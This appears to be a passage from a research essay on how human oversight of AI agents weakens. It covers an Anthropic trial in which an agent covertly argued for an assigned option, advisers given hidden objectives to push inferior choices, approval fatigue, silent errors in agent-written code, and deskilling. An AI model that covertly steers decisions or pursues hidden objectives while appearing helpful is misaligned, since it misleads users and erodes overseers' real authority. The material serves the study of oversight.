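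It isn't obvious that anything went wrong here. The participants knew little about farming, the agent gave them honest arguments, and most found some of those arguments good enough to repeat. People consult advisers because an adviser may change their minds. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind quoted by 新智元, called the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, since the agent made its case openly and only the coin flip was secret. But "ordinary persuasion" doesn't quite fit either, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. When there is a good case for each option, people who hear only one case are likely to find it convincing, whichever it is. As a result, the coin flip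 led people with the same data and similar training to defend opposite choices.

The repeated arguments are not enough to tell whether the agent persuaded people. Some participants may have weighed an argument and accepted it, while others may have gone along with the agent and repeated its argument later when the researchers asked for a reason. A human colleague who spoke first and argued for one side might have been just as influential. The trial did not test this, so it cannot show that people yield more to an AI than to another person.

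The agent's influence matters little when one analyst is making a purely technical choice between equally defensible options, because picking either one loses no accuracy. But yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost measure different things that a cooperative might want, and the board had left its analyst to decide which mattered more. The agent's arguments deserved consideration, but its preference for an option was no evidence of what the farmers would want. The board would also have believed that an experienced person had considered both measures, when in many cases the analyst had considered only one.

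Asking people whether the AI helped them would not reveal the influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of their users called them helpful. A well-informed friend could have spotted the bad advice, because Sabour and colleagues had designed one of the four options in each problem to be the best. A friend would have had no such clear error to spot in the Anthropic trial, because another competent analyst might have given the same advice.

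In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) similarly concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An employer would learn more by imitating the trial, varying which option the agent presents and checking whether people's choices change with it.

### How far the trial applies

The trial shows how people respond to an agent that argues for one side, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use. The hidden instructions made the agent's preferences stronger and more one-sided than they might otherwise have been. The trial used only one task and synthetic data, and the result would not affect any farmer.

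The participants were also new to the subject. They had passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, but they didn't know the farms. An analyst who has worked with clinics for a decade may have firm opinions about 30-day and 60-day readmissions before seeing the agent's output. Although the participants were described as experts, slightly less than a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis.

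The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most impressive result, and it works best when done before any data are collected. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to owe much to a favourable choice of method. It matters more for borderline results, such as the 17 points on the recommendation.

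The agent also seems to have improved the quality of the work. Another 11 people completed the task without it, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (about three of 50) of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison was not randomised, because those 11 people had chosen to work without AI. They may have differed from the others in skill, experience with coding tools or care, any of which could affect the number of flaws. The gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the agent may not have caused all of it.

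A smaller study suggests that handing over more work to AI does not always make the work sounder. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with the same agentic tool. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and got less done as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this comparison is not randomised either. They all used the tool, so the study compares heavy and light delegation, whereas the Anthropic figures compare people who used an agent with people who didn't.

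An agent may well reduce errors while taking over judgement calls. An employer who counts only mistakes and hours would then see only the improvement. As Turner puts it, an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices its author barely considered.

### Formal and real authority

The same thing can happen without any statistics. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter who receives an AI's shortlist, a credit officer who studies a risk score and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but the system has already ranked the options and filtered the evidence. The recruiter can reject anyone on the shortlist but is unlikely to hire someone who isn't on it.

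*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The recruiter keeps formal authority but loses real authority. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who has the right to reject a proposal but lacks the knowledge to judge it will usually accept what a better-informed subordinate recommends. If the health authority's analyst investigates the choice of cut-off in one report out of five and accepts the agent's choice in the others, the analyst has formal authority over the cut-off in all five reports but real authority over it in only one.

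Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and reputation among the things that increase subordinates' real authority. All three could apply to an analyst with a pile of drafts, a board meeting in the morning and an AI agent whose work has been good so far. In their theory, a superior who gives a subordinate more real authority loses control but encourages initiative, while with an agent the benefit is mostly speed.

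The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to the Anthropic trial in a November 2026 essay, "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) reports the essay's central claim that an AI agent can do much to determine a decision even though somebody else formally makes it. Foss thinks oversight requires reviewers to have the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable, enough independence to consider alternatives to the AI's framing, and effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve.

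Foss considers the trial most relevant to independence. Most participants had relevant expertise, and nobody stopped them from overruling the agent. But if they started from the agent's assumptions, they could still fail to provide an independent check, however conscientiously they worked afterwards. Heil saw a simpler case in a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The users checked that an answer had sources but did not check whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had.

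Foss acknowledges that the comparison with a subordinate is imperfect because an AI agent doesn't have incentives in the usual sense. This may make its influence harder to manage. People who work for years with a finance director who always wants to cut learn to discount that advice. An agent's preferences come from its training and instructions, and a user may not know which way it leans on a question such as how to weight farms. Foss does not conclude that every decision needs a person, or that deference is always bad, since an AI may suggest better assumptions than people would choose themselves. Foss also warns against treating the trial's 86% as the rate at which experts generally defer to agents.

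Some official bodies now want human reviewers to have more than formal authority. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on automated decisions in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Many of the choices in the Anthropic trial would fail that standard, even though the participants did far more than click to approve.

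### Several approvals, one set of assumptions

In ordinary use, agents aren't randomly assigned a side to favour, so Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without instructions to take one. It chose the same combination of options across five decisions in 91% of 123 runs. With two options per decision, there are 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular one in about 3% of runs.

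A consistent default may be better than a random one for a single analyst, but it becomes a problem when an organisation treats agreement among several people as confirmation. Foss imagines three departments that each recommend the same investment after using the same AI system. Their agreement may reflect assumptions they share through that system, so the three recommendations may amount to only one evaluation.

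A shared default could make analysts agree more often than they would independently. If analysts working without AI split evenly between the 30-day and 60-day cut-offs, three of them working independently would all choose the same one 25% of the time. If all three use an agent that favours 30 days, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will all agree 64% of the time. The 86% comes from an agent instructed to advocate, so an ordinary agent's default may have a smaller effect. But an organisation rarely relies on a single judgement call, and the agent may bring the same default to every one.

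This resembles the problem of correlated errors, except that returning to the data can expose a shared mistake but won't contradict a shared assumption that is defensible. A board often learns that a question has more than one reasonable answer because its analysts disagree, so a board that sees three matching reports has less reason to ask whether there is another answer. IT之家 reports that the researchers also worry about AI safety reviews, where the reviewers may rely on the same kind of model they are examining.

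Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Organisations could also give different departments different AI models, but this would help only if the models had different defaults. The trial used one main configuration of one agent, so it cannot show whether defaults differ between models.

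## How checking declines with repeated use

An analyst who accepts an agent's choice of cut-off once may simply have found its argument convincing. Drift develops over months, as the same agent sends new drafts each week, but most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. A simple loop could cause this drift. Each draft the analyst accepts without trouble raises their trust in the agent, so they check fewer drafts and find fewer errors. To the analyst, this looks the same as the agent making few errors, so their trust rises again.

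Even a diligent analyst may check an agent's work less over time. If the agent is reliable, this is sensible, because the time could go to something more useful. But most of what the analyst knows about the agent's reliability comes from checking its work, so they get less new evidence as they check less.

### When a check stops seeming worthwhile

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how a reasonable analyst can stop too early. Let e be the share of drafts that the analyst believes are wrong, d the chance that a check catches an error when there is one, L the loss from letting an error through, and k the cost of a check. A check is worth making as long as

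edL > k

Suppose an uncaught error costs 100 times as much as a check (L = 100k) and a check catches half of all errors (d = 0.5). Checking is worthwhile as long as the analyst believes more than 2% of drafts are wrong.

A new analyst knows nothing about the agent and considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Whenever a check finds nothing, the analyst counts the draft as correct. After n clean checks in a row, the believed error rate is

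e = 1/(n + 2)

This is 50% at the start, about 8% after ten clean checks and 2% after 48, when the analyst stops checking.

Suppose the agent is actually wrong 4% of the time. A check is then worth twice its cost, so the analyst should keep checking. But each check has only a 2% chance of finding an error (4% × 0.5), so about 38% of analysts (0.98⁴⁸) would find nothing in 48 checks and stop.

The mistake comes partly from bad luck and partly from treating a clean check as proof that the draft was right, even though checks miss half of the errors. An analyst who allowed for missed errors would keep checking until about 98 checks had come back clean, and only about 14% of such analysts would get that far without catching an error.

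Analysts who catch an error keep checking only for a while. Each error they find raises their estimate of the error rate enough to justify about 50 more checks, but they find only one more error per 50 checks on average. With these numbers, every analyst eventually goes long enough without finding an error to stop checking.

Stopping can be justified. If the agent made errors in only 1% of drafts, a check would be worth only half the effort it takes, and accepting the drafts unread would be warranted deference. But the analyst can't easily tell an agent with a 1% error rate from one with a 4% error rate, because a clean record is only about twice as likely with the first. The chance of 48 clean checks in a row is 79% at the 1% error rate and 38% at the 4% rate.

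### Errors that come to light elsewhere

An analyst who has stopped checking can still learn about errors in other ways. A clinic manager may complain that the figures are wrong, a program may fail its tests, or another department may publish a different number. In the model, one complaint after 48 clean checks raises the analyst's estimate of the error rate from 2% to 3.9%. The expected benefit of a check is then almost twice what is needed to justify it, so the analyst resumes checking for at least another 49 drafts.

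This works much less well if the analyst also counts unchecked drafts as correct when nobody complains about them. After 500 drafts without a known error, a first complaint raises the believed error rate only to about 0.4%, far below the 2% needed to restart checking, which would take ten complaints. An error is also easier to dismiss as a one-off after a longer period without complaints.

Discovering a mistake can prompt people to check AI output more carefully, but whether and how soon they discover it depends on the work. A programmer whose code fails a test finds out within minutes, while an analyst who wrongly recommends keeping a clinic open may never find out, because the health authority would have to measure readmissions again and someone would have to trace the difference back to the AI's draft.

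### Models of reliance and effort

The analyst in this model changes behaviour as soon as the calculation changes, which real people seldom do. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) modelled operators who supervise an automatic system and can switch to manual control. In decision field theory, a preference builds up over time as a person considers the options. Gao and Lee extended this psychological theory to a series of linked decisions, with the operator's preference for automatic or manual control evolving from one to the next. If checking works in a similar way, an analyst would keep checking for a while after the calculation had stopped favouring it, and once they had stopped, one complaint might not be enough to make them start again.

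*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models another cause of declining effort, which applies even when people know exactly how reliable the AI is. The model adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority. In it, a person puts in effort to find out which of several projects is best, and an AI may find out as well. The more likely the AI is to find out, the more often the person's own search is unnecessary, so the person has less reason to put in effort.

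In the simplest version, the person's chance of finding the answer is 1 − E if the AI has the final say and 1 − βE if the person has it. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the person values the AI's preferred project compared with their own favourite. If β is 0.8 and E rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the person's chance of finding the answer falls from 50% to 10% if the AI has the final say, and from 60% to 28% even if the person has it.

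This can leave an organisation worse off. Suppose a person wants exactly what the organisation wants and, working alone, always finds the best project. If they are given an AI that finds it half the time, their own success rate also drops to half, and together they find the best project only 75% of the time. The example assumes that people always succeed when they try hard enough. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, because people will then try harder. That holds only if effort responds strongly to the AI's quality and the person's interests are close to the organisation's.

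Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's signal about a candidate or make the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. The recruiter investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter makes no mistakes when the AI is useless, because they investigate everyone, or when it is perfect, because its signal is always right. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes follows a confident signal that is wrong, so making an AI more precise can make the final decisions worse.

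### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each had an hour to judge 44 applications for a software job purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results come from the remaining 32, on which they received none.

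Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent about 30 seconds on each application. Those whose AI was 85% accurate spent about 19 seconds, roughly the same as recruiters without AI. The recruiters with the more accurate AI also followed its recommendations more often. This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is more accurate.

The evidence that their decisions suffered is much weaker. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI and 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI. The one-point difference between the last two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for confidence, recruiters with the less accurate AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

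Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% by following it. Their overrides lowered their score by about 11 percentage points. Paying more attention might not have helped, since recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. This undermines the assumption in both economic models that effort leads people to the right answer. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is hard to know what the recruiters were reacting to.

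The experiment found little evidence of decline over time. The effect of each AI on accuracy was almost the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications. Recruiters with the 75% AI sped up, from about 33 seconds per application to 28, without becoming less accurate. Dell'Acqua suggests that recruiters may have been getting tired but also more efficient. An hour is too short to show what happens once an AI is part of someone's routine.

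### Drivers over four weeks

Some of the clearest evidence that people change as they get used to automation comes from cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, has lent people cars with partial automation and recorded how they drive. In one study, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They could use adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car in front, or Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Both systems require drivers to stay attentive.

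*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* counted drivers as disengaged when they were using electronic devices or had taken their hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, there was little or no difference in disengagement at first between driving manually and driving with either system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start. Hagerty quotes Ian Reagan, the study's lead author, as saying that by then they were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

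The researchers then repeated the analysis with 29 new drivers, again over four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* divides them into groups of ten, ten and nine. According to CarExpert, the first group had the standard Volvo system, the second had improved lane centring and the third had updated attention reminders. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first.

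The third group showed no such rise, but only because its members were distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that, throughout the month, they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Reagan could not say whether the software explained the differences between groups. Each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual drivers could have produced those differences.

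Unlike most research on AI advice, these studies observe the same people before and after they become used to a system. But they measure attention rather than its consequences, and a driver who glances at a phone on an empty motorway may miss nothing. Supervising a car also differs from reviewing drafts, because the driver has to watch continuously for something that could happen in the next second, while the analyst can put a draft aside and come back to it.

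A system's design may affect how far people withdraw. In some cars, the automation switches off as soon as the driver tries to steer, while in others the driver can steer along with it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to the first kind were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. An agent that discards its plan whenever the analyst edits a line might discourage editing in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

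### Programmers who stop approving each step

The largest dataset on repeated use of an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

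Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

One reading is that oversight declines because people who start by checking each action find nearly all of them harmless and stop looking, as the loop predicts. Interrupting once every 11 turns is a weak substitute for approving every step, and many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

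Anthropic prefers the other reading, that users change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are watching for mistakes. They may also have learned which moments need their attention. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when necessary, and a user who reads the plan and tests the result may supervise better than one who clicks "approve" 60 times.

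Some of Anthropic's other findings fit this more favourable reading. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff therefore probably intervened less at least partly because the agent needed less help. In its later study of expertise, Anthropic found that when a session ran into trouble, experts reached a confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. People who understand the task can apparently let the agent do more and still rescue it. But a person can use the tool many times without gaining expertise in the task.

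Neither reading reliably describes how individuals change. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in mid-February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start, perhaps because they were confident programmers who disliked permission requests. The default setting matters too, since some people would turn on automatic approval as soon as they discovered it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

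Even a rise in both automatic approval and interruptions is ambiguous, because different users could account for each. If users who approve everything rarely interrupt, while those who still approve each step interrupt often, the averages would look the same as if everyone had moved to active monitoring. The refusal rate is also missing, and new users may refuse enough actions at the approval stage that they correct the agent more often overall than experienced users do.

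Better measurements could distinguish between the two readings. Several of the measurements below resemble the warning signs that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

| What to measure as users gain experience | If oversight is declining | If users are shifting to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in automatically approved sessions | Rare, or mostly because the agent is slow | Common, and mostly corrections |
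| Time spent reviewing finished work | Falls, and does not grow with difficulty | Grows with difficulty and stakes |
| Requests for more evidence when the stakes rise | Become rarer | Continue |
| Planted errors caught | Fall | Stay level or rise |

Planted errors would be the most informative measure because they don't require guessing what a pause or an interruption means. The other measures are easier to collect but also easier to fake. If a health authority judged its analysts by how long they kept drafts open, the analysts could leave drafts open without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that employers could use such records for surveillance.

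Whatever the answer is for programmers, it may not apply to other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise after the fact, because people can test and compare it before releasing it. An analyst who lets an agent run freely has no test suite that will fail if the agent combines two clinics' data by mistake.

### Checks that miss the error

Even for software, passing tests does not prove that an AI's work is correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, and in two it made a silent error that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

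Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five 79% of the time. People who described themselves as more experienced with AI agents did no better or worse, though 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference. But advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, compared with 17% for beginners.

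In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it.

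In terms of the model, these people had a low d, and many did not know it. Someone who runs a weak check, finds nothing and counts the code as correct gains trust just as quickly as someone who checks well. An employer who only counts checks would miss the difference. (The value of d can also fall over time if people lose the skill to check, which is a separate problem.)

The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure prompts people to look closely again but that the effect fades quickly. It would fade far faster than in the model, where one discovered error leads to about 50 more checks.

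That comparison is weak because the second group had only six people. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent errors before seeing a visible failure and 40% afterwards, which is also evidence against a strong effect. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the second group's rate should have returned to about 39% instead of dropping to 9%. The correct code may have actively reassured people, or the group may have been unlucky or less skilled.

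After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed, including failures they had missed. They then fixed 51% of silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone could explain part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that repeated use need not make people worse at checking if they find out what they missed.

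One participant in an earlier round of interviews described what usually happens without such feedback: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. That is sensible if they judge the stakes and the agent correctly, but the confidence ratings in the experiment suggest that people often misjudge their own work.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

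Mitchell and colleagues take a stronger view than Anthropic. They argue that current agents damage the abilities on which supervision depends, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame the design of the agents more than the people using them. An agent generates plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, then repeatedly asks for approval. The user is meant to judge each request while doing their own work. After enough harmless requests, users approve automatically, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

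Their argument combines several causes that are separate in the model. Repeated success lowers e, the error rate that people expect. Tiredness and long, technical output raise k, the time and effort a proper check takes. Lack of practice lowers d. Any of these changes alone can end checking, but they call for different remedies. A break reduces tiredness but doesn't help a well-rested analyst who is wrongly convinced that the agent makes no mistakes.

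Mitchell and colleagues also describe a second loop, in the training of AI models. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without reading. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The programming experiment gives the objection some support, because participants improved between rounds of a single session. But the participants had just seen their mistakes, which analysts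 seldom do.

Better tools, such as ones that show an agent's reasoning more clearly, may not solve the problem, though Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help. A tired person may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. The researchers also reject the idea that aligning AI systems better with what people want will soon make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet shown that this can be done and some laws require oversight now.

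The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues gathers evidence from aviation, medicine and other fields, along with programmers' accounts of their own boredom, but it does not follow any overseers to see whether their checking gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree with Anthropic that asking people to approve every action is a poor form of supervision. Anthropic thinks experienced users replace it with something better, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they can, because today's agents don't give users enough information, in a form they can follow, to know when to step in.

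### The shortage of long studies

Very few studies follow the same professionals for months to see whether they check an AI less carefully. The recruiters worked for an hour and the programmers for one session. The drivers took part for a month, but they were volunteers using a car, and the researchers recorded their attention rather than missed hazards. Anthropic's records cover about five months of real work, but they compare users with different amounts of experience and can't be used to count the errors those users let through. The loop is plausible, and parts of it have good support, but nobody has measured how quickly checking declines in an office or a hospital, or at what level it stops declining.

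A direct test could be fairly small. A health authority could plant three errors in the drafts that each of 30 analysts receives in their first month with an agent, and three more a year later. The 90 errors at each point would be roughly enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 50% to 30%. The test would need somewhat more errors if a few analysts caught nearly everything and others almost nothing. The two sets of errors would also have to be equally hard to spot, which the authority could check by giving the later set to a second group of analysts who were new to the agent.

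## Loss of the skill needed to judge

An analyst who has stopped checking an agent's drafts can start again only if they still know how. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why they might not. Designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. In practice, people watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. They then have to handle the hardest cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

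An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an operator who has only watched the process for years may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also tend to take over when something is already going wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

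The health authority's analyst could end up in the same position. Suppose the agent drafts findings on routine clinics for two years, and then one clinic changes its records system and the agent's figures stop making sense. The analyst then has to do a difficult analysis by hand after two years without practising on easier ones.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The first automated plants also relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and later operators would not have that experience. The paper is mainly an argument and gives no estimate of how fast skill disappears.

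### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

Deskilling can mean that an analyst who once knew how to estimate a clinic's effect forgets how, or that one hired after the agent was introduced never learns. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still forming one. The same person can do both, as when an experienced programmer starts on an unfamiliar library. The distinction also reveals a gap in the evidence. Records of AI use at work come mostly from skilled people and don't show who is learning what, while controlled experiments on learning mostly involve students and novices and can't show what happens over years on the job.

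Airline pilots are the classic example of people who might forget a skill that automation has taken over. For their 2014 paper "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit", Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

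An analyst's job is almost entirely that kind of thinking, so the result is not reassuring. But the experiment was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they relied on automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from four Polish clinics that introduced a system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 19 doctors performed without the system. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience. Once the clinics had introduced the system, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether it was on.

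The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the roughly three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of the 648 done without AI in the roughly three months afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

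With the AI on, the adenoma detection rate in the later period was 25.3%. A trial run only in those months would have shown a gain of about three points from using the AI, even though doctors had found adenomas more often before it was introduced than they did with its help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI because the doctors in them may do worse than usual when it is off.

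However, the drop may have had causes other than the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the extra workload might explain the drop (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment did not account for. The clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI.

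Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That would be a change in attention, and attention might recover much faster than lost knowledge. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

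In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 other doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
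| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies measured different things. The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but after it was removed they showed no clear benefit once researchers accounted for differences between patients.

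Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the effect may be temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors had almost a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

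*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years in Japan and found no decline in unaided detection. This result is harder to reconcile with the Polish study, because the Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths, which would make the overall detection rate a poor measure of skill.

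Sánchez reviewed research on clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. After van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others published letters about that study, Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary decline plausible but do not establish that experienced doctors lose the skill itself.

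### People who are still learning

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Only some could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

Those who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not. According to Anthropic, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, or working out when and why code is wrong, which people need to be able to do to supervise a coding agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, so they learned less for little or no gain in speed.

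Shen and Tamkin identified six ways participants used the AI. In three, people stayed mentally engaged and still learned. Those who handed over the coding completely gained some speed but learned less. Participants chose their own approach, though, so those who stayed engaged may have been keener to learn. The quiz also covered only a short first encounter with one library, and some of the AI users might have caught up if they had kept working with that library.

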